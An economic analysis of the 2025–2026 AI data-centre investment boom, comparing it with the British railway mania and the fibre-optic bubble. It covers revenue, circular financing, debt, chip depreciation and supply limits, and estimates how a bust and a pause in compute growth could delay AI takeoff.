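Wachter and Wachter divide the companies' worldwide spending by American output, which makes the boom look bigger than it is. Their totals also include spending on facilities such as Amazon's warehouses, but leave out smaller builders, which spent about $38 billion in 2025. Parekh puts the peak of the AI boom at 3.6% of output, but that figure comes from a chart that does not define the investment it counts. Despite these problems, AI spending in 2026 was clearly a larger share of the economy than spending in the fiber boom, and a much smaller share than spending in Britain's railway boom.

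As recently as January 2026, the AI boom did not look unusual. *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), found that AI investment had risen about as much as investment did in America's shale oil boom, and half as much as computer and software investment did in the 1990s. But the bulletin's data ended in 2025, and the largest companies' spending has roughly doubled since.

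### Signs of a shortage

Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Executives spending this much have an obvious reason to say so. James Crowe of Level 3 said much the same about fiber in 2000. But he was relying on a forecast of internet traffic, while Hood could point to sales. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had grown 48% in a year, and Google Cloud's had more than doubled. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion only because other companies were late delivering capacity it had ordered.

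AI developers' revenue has grown even faster. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025, $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and almost $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). OpenAI's revenue tripled in a year, reaching $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

These sales are better evidence of demand than the amount of text that AI models process. *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites figures showing that Google's services processed 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024 and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, a 330-fold increase. But the price of a token has been falling. Fiber carriers' traffic also grew rapidly, and many went bankrupt because their prices fell faster than traffic grew.

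Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue is 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. If that is right, the existing data centers are not idle, and so far companies have not built more than they can run profitably. The estimate depends on how long chips last, because a chip that lasts three years costs twice as much per year as one that lasts six.

### What the next two years require

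The companies have already committed to many more data centers. Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue would have to grow 64% a year to cover the cost of those due in the next two years. At that rate, revenue would rise from $143 to about $385 for every $100 that today's data centers cost each year. If that would only just cover the costs, yearly costs are set to almost quadruple.

The table shows what slower or faster growth would mean on that assumption.

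| Revenue growth per year | Revenue after two years, per $100 of today's yearly cost | Share of costs covered |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $242 | 63% |
| 48% | $313 | 81% |
| 64% | $385 | 100% |
| 100% | $572 | 149% |

Revenue growing at Azure's current rate would leave almost a fifth of the costs uncovered, while growth at Google Cloud's rate would cover them easily. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said the company's cloud business can grow more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. Cloud companies' AI revenue is probably growing faster than their cloud revenue as a whole, which includes slower-growing sales of ordinary storage and computing. The shortage also limits growth, because companies can't sell capacity they don't have.

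So 64% is possible, but it leaves little room for growth to fall short. Warren and Gildea add that companies can still cut orders for chips they have not received, which would reduce the growth they need. Other commitments may be harder to cancel. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet alone had $924 billion in purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet started and other obligations.

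MacCarthy expects the shortage to turn into a glut and thinks the contraction will be large enough to hurt the whole economy. He compares AI data centers to railroads and internet networks. The shortage itself may last a while, however. MacCarthy cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that demand will be about 56 gigawatts in 2027, when 51 gigawatts of new data centers will start up, and 86 gigawatts in 2028, when 68 will. (Data center capacity is often measured by the electricity it uses.)

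The shortage forecast for 2028 would disappear if demand were just 21% lower than predicted. Britain's railway revenue in 1850 was about a third below what the traffic takers would have predicted. The same error here would reduce 2028 demand to 57 gigawatts and leave a surplus of 11 gigawatts.

Requests for sites and power also overstate demand, because developers sometimes ask several electric utilities to supply the same project. Adding up the requests then counts one data center several times, much as the traffic takers' forecasts counted the same coach passengers several times. New rules have begun to remove these "phantom" projects from the utilities' waiting lists.

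Local opposition may prevent some overbuilding. Texas and New York have halted the construction of new AI data centers, and Heatmap, an energy news site, counts $260 billion worth of projects cancelled in 2026. Even so, the research firm SemiAnalysis expects data center capacity to double in 2027.

### When the customer's money comes from the seller

Circular financing can also make revenue misleading, because the company selling the computing has given its customer the money to pay for it.

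Suppose a cloud company invests $8 billion in an AI lab. The lab earns $4 billion from its own customers and spends all $12 billion on computing from the cloud company, which spends $9 billion to provide it. The cloud company's revenue is then 133% of its costs, and the data center is full. But only $4 billion of that revenue came from the lab's customers, enough to cover 44% of the costs. If the cloud company stops investing before the lab's sales grow, the lab can pay for only a third of the computing it was buying.

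The same thing could happen with money from outside investors, although the cloud company would then have less of its own money at risk. Warren and Gildea's 143% is less reassuring if it includes payments that labs make with investors' money. If those payments made up more than 30% of the revenue, the rest would not cover the cost of the data centers.

The two largest independent AI labs differ in how much of their spending is covered by customers. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that grew because the company had become more valuable. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, so its customers were in effect paying for its computing. OpenAI used up $3.7 billion in cash in the first quarter, on revenue of $5.7 billion, so investors were covering roughly 40% of its spending.

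Both have promised to buy far more. Anthropic's draft prospectus, which Reuters reported on in September, listed at least $518 billion in computing commitments over about a decade, about 80% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. By November, when it first sold shares to the public, one estimate put its total committed spending at $895 billion, with about half due by 2030. Spread evenly over 2027–2030, that half would come to about $112 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow by about two-thirds to match that. That is not much for a company growing so quickly, but two customers supply nearly a quarter of its revenue.

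OpenAI has a bigger gap between its commitments and its revenue. It has committed to spending roughly $1.4 trillion on infrastructure over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. Its first-quarter revenue was equivalent to $23 billion a year, and it does not expect a profit until 2029 or 2030. HSBC analysts estimated that it needed about $207 billion more than it had secured.

These promises matter to the hyperscalers, which build data centers to fulfil them. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area has become more likely to spread to others. It also notes that spillovers were limited in recent market swings.

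### Borrowing to build

The largest technology companies used to pay for their data centers out of profits. In 2023, their capital spending took about 40% of the cash their businesses generated. The bond manager PIMCO estimates that it will take 94% in 2026 and 2027, according to Global Rift. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had $62 billion in cash left after capital spending in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, only Microsoft had any cash left.

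The hyperscalers have borrowed to make up the difference. The Bank of England estimates that their AI-related bond sales will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). The Bank also puts the hyperscalers' total exposure at just over $4 trillion. According to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026), that figure includes leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment as well as debt. Many of these commitments work like debt, since a company that has signed a lease owes rent whether or not customers arrive.

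Some of the risk falls on other companies. A hyperscaler may ask a contractor to build a data center and then rent it under a long contract with an exit clause. If demand disappoints, the hyperscaler can leave, but the contractor still has to repay its lenders. *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a BIS warning that companies disclose little about such deals and that several lenders may be relying on the same asset as security. The BIS also says the construction and engineering firms have comparatively weak finances.

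The BIS has become more worried over the year. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues described the risks to financial stability as moderate. But they were puzzled that private lenders charged AI companies about the same interest as other borrowers while shareholders expected enormous profits. They concluded that either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were too optimistic. Both could also be right. Lenders don't share in a company's success, so they care only about the chance that it will fail, and a company could have an average chance of failing and an unusually good chance of becoming very profitable.

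By June the BIS was warning that disappointing returns could lead to a sudden loss of funding and a long investment bust. The next month, *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) listed overinvestment and weaker credit quality among the main risks if expectations of AI proved too optimistic. It reports that AI companies raised $243 billion through bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023.

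Lenders have since become more selective. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, pays about 7% interest on 96% of its debt because most of the customers behind that debt have top credit ratings. But *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that buyers of its ordinary bonds, which pay for its next data centers, want returns of 15–16%. A data center that costs $10 billion and earns $1.2 billion a year before interest would make a yearly profit of $500 million if its owner borrowed the full cost at 7%, but would lose $300 million a year at 15%. Higher interest rates can therefore stop a project even when customers are waiting for it.

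Shareholders have been nervous too. *Dead Load* (Rastogi, 2026) notes that the main index of American chip stocks fell 12.25% on November 5, 2026, leaving it more than a third below its June peak. Yet two weeks later Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial share sale in history, and its shares opened 34% above the offer price. Investors were still willing to buy shares in AI companies, at least those with fast-growing sales.

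### What the builders must believe

Wachter and Wachter take the spending as given and ask how much more productive AI must have become to justify it. In their model, companies keep buying equipment until another dollar's worth would earn just enough to cover its wear and the return investors require. The best amount of equipment then rises in proportion to productivity, so if productivity doubles, companies should own twice as much.

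The next step is to estimate how much equipment the companies are adding. In 2022 the five companies spent $155 billion, which Wachter and Wachter assume was just enough to replace what had worn out. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies owned $620 billion of it. Between 2024 and 2027 they are expected to spend $2,452 billion. That is enough to raise the total to 2.7 times its old level:

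- $1,050 billion buys the additional equipment.
- $155 billion replaces a quarter of the original equipment in the first year.
- $1,250 billion replaces a quarter of the larger total in each of the next three years.

The companies are acting as though AI had made their equipment 2.7 times as productive. In the model, the AI sector's annual output rises from about $870 billion before the boom to $2.34 trillion by the end of 2027. This increase alone adds about 5 percentage points to American economic growth between now and 2030.

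The paper also describes much larger gains, up to 58 percentage points of extra growth by 2030, which require one or two more jumps of the same size. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of a jump in each of two years because AI forecasts are so uncertain. They did not infer that chance from the spending.

Even the 2.7 figure depends heavily on the estimate for 2027, which makes up 44% of the total. None of the companies had published a formal budget for that year. Applying the same method only to 2024–2026 gives a productivity increase of about 2.0 times.

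A larger problem, which Wachter and Wachter discuss, is that the method measures what managers believe and cannot show whether they are right. In 1999, it would have correctly found that fiber companies expected an enormous increase in demand, but their expectations would have been a terrible forecast.

Competition also makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose it has led the companies to own 1.5 times as much equipment as they otherwise would, which is similar to the BIS model's estimate of excess investment. Productivity would then need to have risen only 1.8-fold to explain the rest of the increase.

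Wachter and Wachter respond by calculating the increase separately for each company, as if each expected to be the only survivor and its equipment were useful only for its own AI. The results are 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. They take this as a sign that the companies expect a large improvement even without strategic competition. But the companies use broadly similar technology, so it is hard to see why AI would make Oracle's equipment so much more productive than Amazon's. Oracle started out much smaller and more likely expects to win a larger share of the market, and if several companies expect that, some of them will be wrong.

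### Are they building because of one another?

Some executives have said they would rather build too much than too little. On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater for his company than the risk of overinvesting. In a podcast interview in September 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he thought the risk of moving too slowly was higher.

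Rivalry can produce this attitude by making shortages more expensive. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 units. Each idle unit costs a company $1, and each unit it cannot supply costs it $1 in lost profit. It should build 150 units. Now suppose the customers it turns away switch permanently to a competitor, so each missing unit costs $3. The company should then build 175 units, even though its demand forecast has not changed, and it will have some idle capacity three-quarters of the time.

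Much of that extra $2 is business that companies take from one another, so each is insuring itself against a loss that would mostly be a competitor's gain.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a choice much like this one at a New York Times conference in December 2025. Data centers take so long to build that he had to decide well in advance how much computing to buy. If he bought too little, he would lose customers to competitors, but if he bought too much, the company might not earn enough to pay for it and could even go bankrupt. The risk of bankruptcy limits how much computing a lab will buy to compete, though less so for a company like Alphabet, which has a large and profitable older business.

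Anthropic's commitments have grown enormously since then, but so have its sales. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than three times its revenue for all of 2025. Even a company with no competitors would have bought much more computing after growing that much.

Jassy's explanation of Amazon's spending is more ambiguous. In October he called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, "but that's not the world that we live in". He could mean that customers want the capacity now, or that they would get it from Microsoft or Google if Amazon waited. Both explanations depend partly on competition, since a monopolist could make its customers wait, but in the first Amazon is building for customers who are ready to pay.

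The companies' spending plans have also moved together. Between January and July 2026, Amazon raised its plan for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion, Alphabet raised its plan by $20 billion, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by $15 billion and the top by $10 billion. They may have been reacting to one another, but a surge in demand would have had the same effect because they sell to many of the same customers. It would be better evidence of a race if a company raised its plans after a competitor's announcement when its own orders had not changed.

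Orders explain some of the plans. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on its agreements to supply OpenAI with 2 gigawatts of capacity and Anthropic with 5. In such cases the cloud company is building for a customer with a signed contract, and the race may be mainly between the labs. The cloud company is still exposed to that race, as JDS Uniphase was to the race between fiber networks.

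Meta has less of this protection because it builds mainly for its own use. It told investors in October that its AI, Muse, was very expensive to run but would become profitable once its sales grew and its costs fell. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. It is therefore building ahead of revenue, at least for this product, and plans to spend $135–145 billion in 2026.

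## How do chips and data centers differ from track and cable?

A railway company that built too early could wait for traffic to grow. Britain's lines of the 1830s took about ten years to reward their shareholders, and the track was still useful by then. The owner of a data center has less time, because Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, now releases a new design every year. But a chip, unlike track, can be moved to a different customer or task, and no company can buy as many chips as it wants.

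### How long chips last

Chips usually become outdated before they stop working. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* suggests that extreme heat may make AI chips fail more often, but enough old ones survive for people to buy them in bulk. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes running a large language model on second-hand Nvidia V100s, a chip from 2017. By March 2026, a V100 sold for $60, 99.4% below its original price. The A100, from 2020, sold for $1,900, 84.2% below its original price.

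Most large buyers spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts, according to *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026). Assuming a longer life lowers the yearly cost and raises reported profit. Citing the pace of AI development, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five on January 1, 2025, which cut its profit for the year by $1.0 billion. On the same day, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which raised its profit by $2.6 billion.

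The investor Michael Burry thinks the chips' real useful life is two or three years. He estimates that depreciating them over that period would reduce the big cloud companies' earnings by more than $176 billion in 2026–2028, according to the National Law Review. The A100's resale price suggests that six years was not too optimistic for that chip. After almost six years, a six-year schedule would have left about 3% of its original cost on the books, but buyers were still paying 16% of that cost. However, they were buying during a shortage, and a glut would have lowered the price.

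The lifespan a company assumes for a chip in its accounts affects reported profits but not the cash the chip brings in, which depends on its rent. In late November 2026, SpaceX was asking $10–12 an hour for each of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, according to Parekh. A server with eight of these chips costs around $600,000, or $75,000 a chip. At $10 an hour, a chip in constant use earns that back in about ten months, before electricity and other running costs. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* similarly finds that new data centers typically repay their cost within a few quarters. If the rent fell to $2.50, repaying the server would take almost three and a half years. A company that bought chips early in the boom may therefore have recovered its money before any glut arrives, while one whose chips arrive just before the glut may never do so.

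Zhang and colleagues report a much faster loss of value, 96% a year, but they measured the revenue share of trained models. They warn against writing off models over the life of the chips that trained them. It would also be a mistake to write off chips over the life of a model, since a data center can run a new model on the same chips.

#### If companies stopped buying

If a fifth of the remaining chips retire each year and none are replaced, 80% are left after one year and 64% after two. This assumes that chips of every age are equally likely to retire. But most AI computing capacity is new, because the world's total has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If every chip instead worked for exactly five years, only those already at least three years old would retire in the first two years, and they make up about 3% of capacity.

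| Years after the last purchase | Capacity left if a fifth retires each year | Capacity left if every chip lasts five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 99% |
| 2 | 64% | 97% |
| 3 | 51% | 91% |
| 4 | 41% | 70% |
| 5 | 33% | 0% |

Owners would also have less reason to retire chips. They usually replace a working chip because a newer one does more with the same space and power, and that reason disappears if nobody is buying newer ones. Nvidia's H100 uses 700 watts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs 7 cents an hour. The similar H200 rented for about $6.50 an hour in late November. Even if cooling and the rest of the server tripled the electricity bill, the rent could fall by more than 90% before switching the chip off saved money. So 64% is probably too low an estimate of what would remain after two years. The chips could lose most of their financial value while providing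 almost as much computing as before.

A surplus of chips should still disappear sooner than a surplus of cable. Twelve years passed without a new transatlantic cable, but few of the chips installed in 2026 will be worth running in 2038.

#### What outlasts the chips

The buildings and power connections last much longer than the chips. CFO Dive reports that Microsoft is spreading the cost of its data centers and offices over 25 years instead of 15, starting in its 2027 financial year. About two-thirds of the $41 billion it spent in the second quarter of 2026 went to short-lived equipment, mainly processors, and the rest to long-lived assets such as data centers and leases, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

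If a company spends $100 billion in those proportions, after six years the chips are worth nothing on its books and the buildings about $25 billion. A buyer of a bankrupt data center company would therefore get less lasting value than the buyers of bankrupt railways and fiber networks did. The site might still be valuable, because a new owner could install new chips without waiting for a power connection, but it might need work first. Alderson notes in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?* that Nvidia's B200 needs liquid cooling, while many older data centers use air.

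The split also lets builders change their plans partway through. A data center takes two or three years to build, and chips take 6–12 months to arrive, so a company can start the building long before it orders most of the equipment. If demand is lower than expected, it can leave the building empty, much as fiber carriers left strands dark. When an analyst asked about overbuilding in July 2026, Microsoft's Amy Hood similarly said the company could adjust the pace of its spending because most of it goes to short-lived equipment, according to Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

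Her argument does not apply to spending a company has already promised. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that some of Alphabet's $1.08 trillion in commitments extend past 2031. By then, many of the chips Alphabet installed in 2026 will be near the end of their accounting lives.

### Moving chips to another customer

A railway between Leeds and Harrogate can carry only people and goods travelling that route, but a chip in Mississippi can be used to answer a question from London and then to help train a model for a company in California. Owners can also move older chips to less demanding work. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes companies moving chips from training to serving customers and then to internal tasks, and estimates that this extends the chips' useful lives two or three times.

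A data center owner that loses its largest customer can offer its chips to customers in other cities, which a railway could not do with its track. In November 2026, after Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips, SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. Anthropic may have wanted newer chips, so its decision is weak evidence that it had too many.

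This flexibility makes idle capacity less likely, but it also exposes owners to more competition. After Britain's railway mania, railway companies kept a near-monopoly on short trips because the alternative routes were much longer. Few data centers are shielded from competitors in this way. If companies build too many in Texas, customers in Virginia can use them too, and rents can fall in both places.

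Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out large clusters, says that rents are still rising sharply for large clusters with fast connections between the chips, and falling mainly for clusters of under 5,000 chips without them. He has a business reason to say this, but the distinction is plausible. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly, so a customer cannot replace one large cluster with ten small ones in different places.

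### When the builder is also the user

A railway company had no use for surplus track, but an AI lab can use spare chips to train models and run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute this way. Labs were still looking for more compute in late 2026. 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports that SpaceX wanted to rent chips immediately to run its Grok models for customers, so that it could train models on all the capacity it had not rented out at its Colossus 2 data center.

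Research can keep a data center full, but it brings in no money until it leads to something the lab can sell. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute, half of it for customers and half for research. Its customers pay $8 billion, and investors provide the other $2 billion. If a quarter of its customers leave, revenue falls to $6 billion, and the lab can move $1.25 billion worth of compute from customers to research. Every chip is still in use, but the lab now needs $4 billion a year from investors instead of $2 billion. If they won't provide more, the lab has to give up a fifth of its compute.

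The extra research therefore requires someone willing to pay for it. Alphabet and Meta can use their advertising profits, so their shareholders would bear the cost. An independent lab has less protection. On a podcast in February 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei imagined buying enough compute for a trillion dollars of revenue and earning only $800 billion. Dubach, in *AI Capex Arms Race*, quotes him as saying "there's no hedge on Earth" that could then save him from bankruptcy.

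The contract determines who loses first when a lab cannot pay for all of its chips. SpaceX's tenants can leave on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX would have to find new ones or bear the loss. Most of the capacity that came online in 2026 was under contracts of up to five years that require the customer to pay whether or not it uses the chips. Under these contracts, the lab bears the loss unless it goes bankrupt, in which case the owner of the chips loses the rent. Tom's Hardware's *GPU depreciation could be the next big crisis coming for AI hyperscalers* describes how some owners, such as CoreWeave, have also borrowed against their chips. If an owner defaults, its lenders could end up with chips that have lost value for the same reason the owner could not pay.

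A lab cannot easily save money by cutting research. Zhang and colleagues find that when a new release puts a developer ahead of its leading competitors, 40–50% of its lead disappears within a year. A lab that stopped training would soon have trouble keeping its customers. Much of the demand for research compute therefore comes from rivalry between labs. That demand would help absorb surplus compute while investors kept funding the race, but it could shrink quickly if they stopped.

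Some labs already have more compute than they can use or afford. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, an article in The Information, cites brokers who said that some start-ups were quietly trying to get rid of servers they had rented. These companies would have kept the servers if research could always make good use of spare chips.

### Waiting for chips and power

AI companies face physical limits on building, whereas Parliament did little to limit railways in the 1840s and lenders did little to limit fiber in the 1990s. A data center needs advanced chips, memory, electricity and a finished building, and a shortage of any one can delay it. JPMorgan estimated in June that chipmakers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, an increase of 43%. Electricity supply may be harder to expand than chip supply. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and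 Chen, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centers will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025.

These supply limits can prevent some overbuilding by giving companies time to learn about demand. Suppose companies expect customers to want 200 units of capacity, but customers want only 100. With no limit on supply, the companies build all 200 at once and have 100 too many. If suppliers can deliver only 120 in the first year, the companies have 20 too many when rents start to fall, and they can cancel the remaining 80. British railway investors had no such warning, because Parliament approved thousands of miles of track before the first of the new lines opened.

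But shortages can also make demand look larger than it is. Imagine that ten companies each need 10 chips, but the manufacturer can make only 50 and divides them in proportion to orders. If every company orders 10, each gets 5. A company that orders 20 while the others order 10 gets about 9, so soon they all order 20. Each still gets 5, but the manufacturer now sees orders for 200 chips. If it expands production to 150, the companies can get the 100 they need and cancel their other orders, leaving a third of the factory's capacity unused.

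The same thing happens when a company places one order with each of several suppliers and plans to cancel all but the first to deliver. Electric utilities have had this problem with data center developers. It is less clear how common duplicate orders are for AI chips. Contracts that require payment make duplicate orders expensive, but a company worried about shortages may still sign up for more capacity than it needs. It cannot cancel the extra, so it has to find another tenant, as the start-ups with unwanted servers were doing.

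Supply showed signs of catching up with demand in late 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. It attributes the fall to new supply rather than weaker demand. For most of the year, the big labs and cloud companies had reserved nearly all new capacity under long contracts. This left so few chips for shorter rentals that the prices of those rentals were a poor guide to the wider market.

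The new supply has three main sources. Nvidia is working with partners to offer more than 600 megawatts of capacity, mostly on leases of one to three years. New American export rules have freed about 300 megawatts that customers abroad had been renting. SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts, some of it for short-term rental, and expects customers to come once it exists. Together they add up to about 8% of the 51 gigawatts of data centers that Morgan Stanley expects to start up in 2027. But a small surplus can lower rents by much more than 8%, because owners of empty capacity will accept almost any price above their running costs.

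SpaceX's plan is the closest of these to the fiber carriers' strategy of building before they had customers. SpaceX's own need for chips makes the plan safer, because the company can use any chips it fails to rent out, if it can afford to.

### Better chips and cheaper methods

Better equipment ruined the fiber business by letting each existing strand carry about 100 times as much data after four years. Chips are improving more slowly. Alderson writes that the energy efficiency of AI hardware has been rising by about 40% a year, or just under fourfold in four years, and concludes that chips should hold their value better than many people fear. Getting that improvement also requires buying new chips, whereas the new fiber equipment multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground.

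A shortage can keep old chips valuable even when new ones are much better. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once joked that nobody would want its Hopper chips, such as the H100, after their successor went on sale. But in November 2026, Nvidia said customers renewing multi-year Hopper rentals were paying twice the original price, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026).

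More efficient methods are more like the new fiber equipment. If a lab finds a way to answer questions with half the computation, it can answer twice as many with the chips it already has. Hood told investors that Microsoft could immediately sell the capacity it gained from greater efficiency, because demand exceeded supply. If supply exceeded demand, the same improvement would add to the surplus.

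Whether more efficient methods leave chips idle depends on how much more customers use AI when its price falls. Suppose 100 chips handle 100 tasks at $1 each, and a new method halves both the computation and the price per task. If customers then want 300 tasks, the work requires 150 chips, but if they want only 150, it requires 75 and leaves 25 idle.

So far, demand for chips has risen as AI has become cheaper. Parekh reports that between late August and late November 2026, the price of Anthropic's tokens fell 49%, while rents for Nvidia's B200 chips rose 48%. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. But three months is a short period, and better models may have attracted customers who would have come without a price cut.

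Over a longer period, the price of AI of a given quality has fallen by about 70% a year in Zhang and colleagues' data. At that rate, use has to grow 3.3-fold each year to keep revenue from falling. The number of tokens Google processes grew about 18-fold a year between May 2024 and May 2026, which is far more than enough. If growth slowed to one doubling a year, as internet traffic did in the late 1990s, revenue would fall by 40% a year.

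## What would a bust do to AI compute and the timing of takeoff?

If AI revenue started to fall, companies would cancel orders for new chips long before they switched off the old ones. Most AI chips are recent and earn far more than their electricity costs, so in the first few years of a bust the world's compute would probably stop growing rather than shrink. The delay to takeoff would depend on how long this pause lasted and how much researchers could achieve with the chips they already had.

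### How takeoff models treat investment

The main models of takeoff don't include busts. In Davidson's 2023 model, the user chooses how fast spending on AI grows. Spending grows faster once AI's economic value becomes obvious, then levels off at a set share of the economy. The AI Futures Project's model also starts from a forecast of compute. It calculates when effective compute will reach the amount needed for an "Automated Coder", which the project defines as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The forecast can include a slowdown, but events within the model can't cause one.

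*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, calculates how much people invest. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI to maximize a typical household's welfare over time. In the standard version, the planner knows in advance how AI will respond to more compute. Epoch AI used a planner partly to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how companies compete, but this choice leaves out what caused past busts, because the planner has no competitors to preempt, has no lenders to repay, and never builds a data center that turns out to be a mistake.

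The planner also has a reason to build smoothly, because the formula in Epoch AI's documentation makes compute more expensive when the world adds it faster. With one simple choice of settings, quadrupling the stock of compute in one year costs 7.5 times the normal price of the original stock, while doubling it in each of two years costs 4.5 times that price in total.

GATE has an option that makes investors uncertain about how much work AI will automate and lets them learn over time. Bad news could then lead to a slowdown. But Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* notes that uncertainty also limits large early investments, so the boom before the slowdown would be smaller. Companies in a race may instead invest more because they are afraid to wait for better information.

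GATE's planner would invest much more than real companies do. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the optimal investment for 2025 in the model was $25 trillion, about 50 times the $500 billion planned for projects such as OpenAI's Stargate data centers. In the BIS model, by contrast, investment is 1.5 times the efficient level. The results differ largely because GATE assumes that enough compute eventually automates all useful work, while the BIS model takes its numbers from companies' accounts and deals. If GATE's estimate of the benefits is right, companies could lose a great deal of money on data centers and still have built too few.

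Spending can also fall sharply even if nobody has made a mistake. In the simple version of Wachter and Wachter's model, a surprise jump in AI productivity justifies owning 2.7 times as much equipment as in 2022. Once companies own that much, they only have to replace what wears out, which costs about $420 billion a year, around 60% less than estimated spending for 2027. Chipmakers would see a severe bust. Spending would stay high only if AI productivity jumped again.

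*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing through takeoff. In the model, compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so competition affects how they use their chips but not how many there are. Anyone studying a bust therefore has to add one to the compute path themselves. Whitfill and colleagues made a web app for this purpose, which converts any compute path into a forecast of AI time horizons.

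### A boom followed by a pause

Suppose a race makes compute quadruple every year for two years, after which it stays flat for two years. Without the race, it would have doubled every year. Either way, compute grows 16-fold over the four years. The table shows when each path reaches a given amount of compute, assuming both double every year after that.

| Compute, relative to the start | Boom and pause | Steady doubling |
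|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| 8 times | Year 1.5 | Year 3 |
| 16 times | Year 2 | Year 4 |
| 32 times, if the pause ends in year 4 | Year 5 | Year 5 |
| 32 times, if the pause ends in year 5 | Year 6 | Year 5 |

If takeoff needs 8 times the original compute, the boom brings it forward by a year and a half, and the bust comes too late to delay it. If it needs 32 times, the boom doesn't help, and the bust delays it only if the pause lasts longer than the two-year lead the boom created.

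The boom also gives researchers about twice as much total computing over the four years as steady doubling, because the extra chips are running from the first year. They could use the chips to run more experiments, and a bust would not erase what they learned. By year four, their algorithms would probably be better than under steady doubling, even though both paths have the same number of chips by then. But companies that buy early pay more for each calculation.

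The comparison is with a world that never had the boom. After the first two years, the choice is instead between a pause and further growth. If compute had kept growing fourfold a year, it would have reached 32 times its original level in year 2.5, so the pause delays that threshold by at least two and a half years. A bust can therefore delay takeoff considerably, even if the boom and bust together make it happen sooner than it would have without the boom.

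### How long a pause would delay AI progress

A pause in compute does not stop progress in algorithms. Suppose compute and algorithms each double every year, so effective compute grows fourfold. If compute freezes for two years, better algorithms still make effective compute grow fourfold over those two years, instead of 16-fold. Once compute starts growing again, it takes one year to make up the missing factor of four. The delay is

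length of the freeze × compute's share of the growth in effective compute,

with growth measured in doublings. Here compute supplies one of the two doublings each year, so its share is half, and a two-year freeze causes a one-year delay.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year, and cite an estimate that the compute used to train leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, compute accounts for about 54% of progress, so a two-year freeze in its growth would delay progress by about 1.1 years. But the estimate for algorithms is extremely uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold a year. The delay would be 1.4 years at the low end of that range and about seven months at the high end.

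The delay is shorter for anything AI was about to achieve when the freeze began. If compute accounts for half of AI progress, a milestone that was six months away takes a year instead, however long the freeze lasts.

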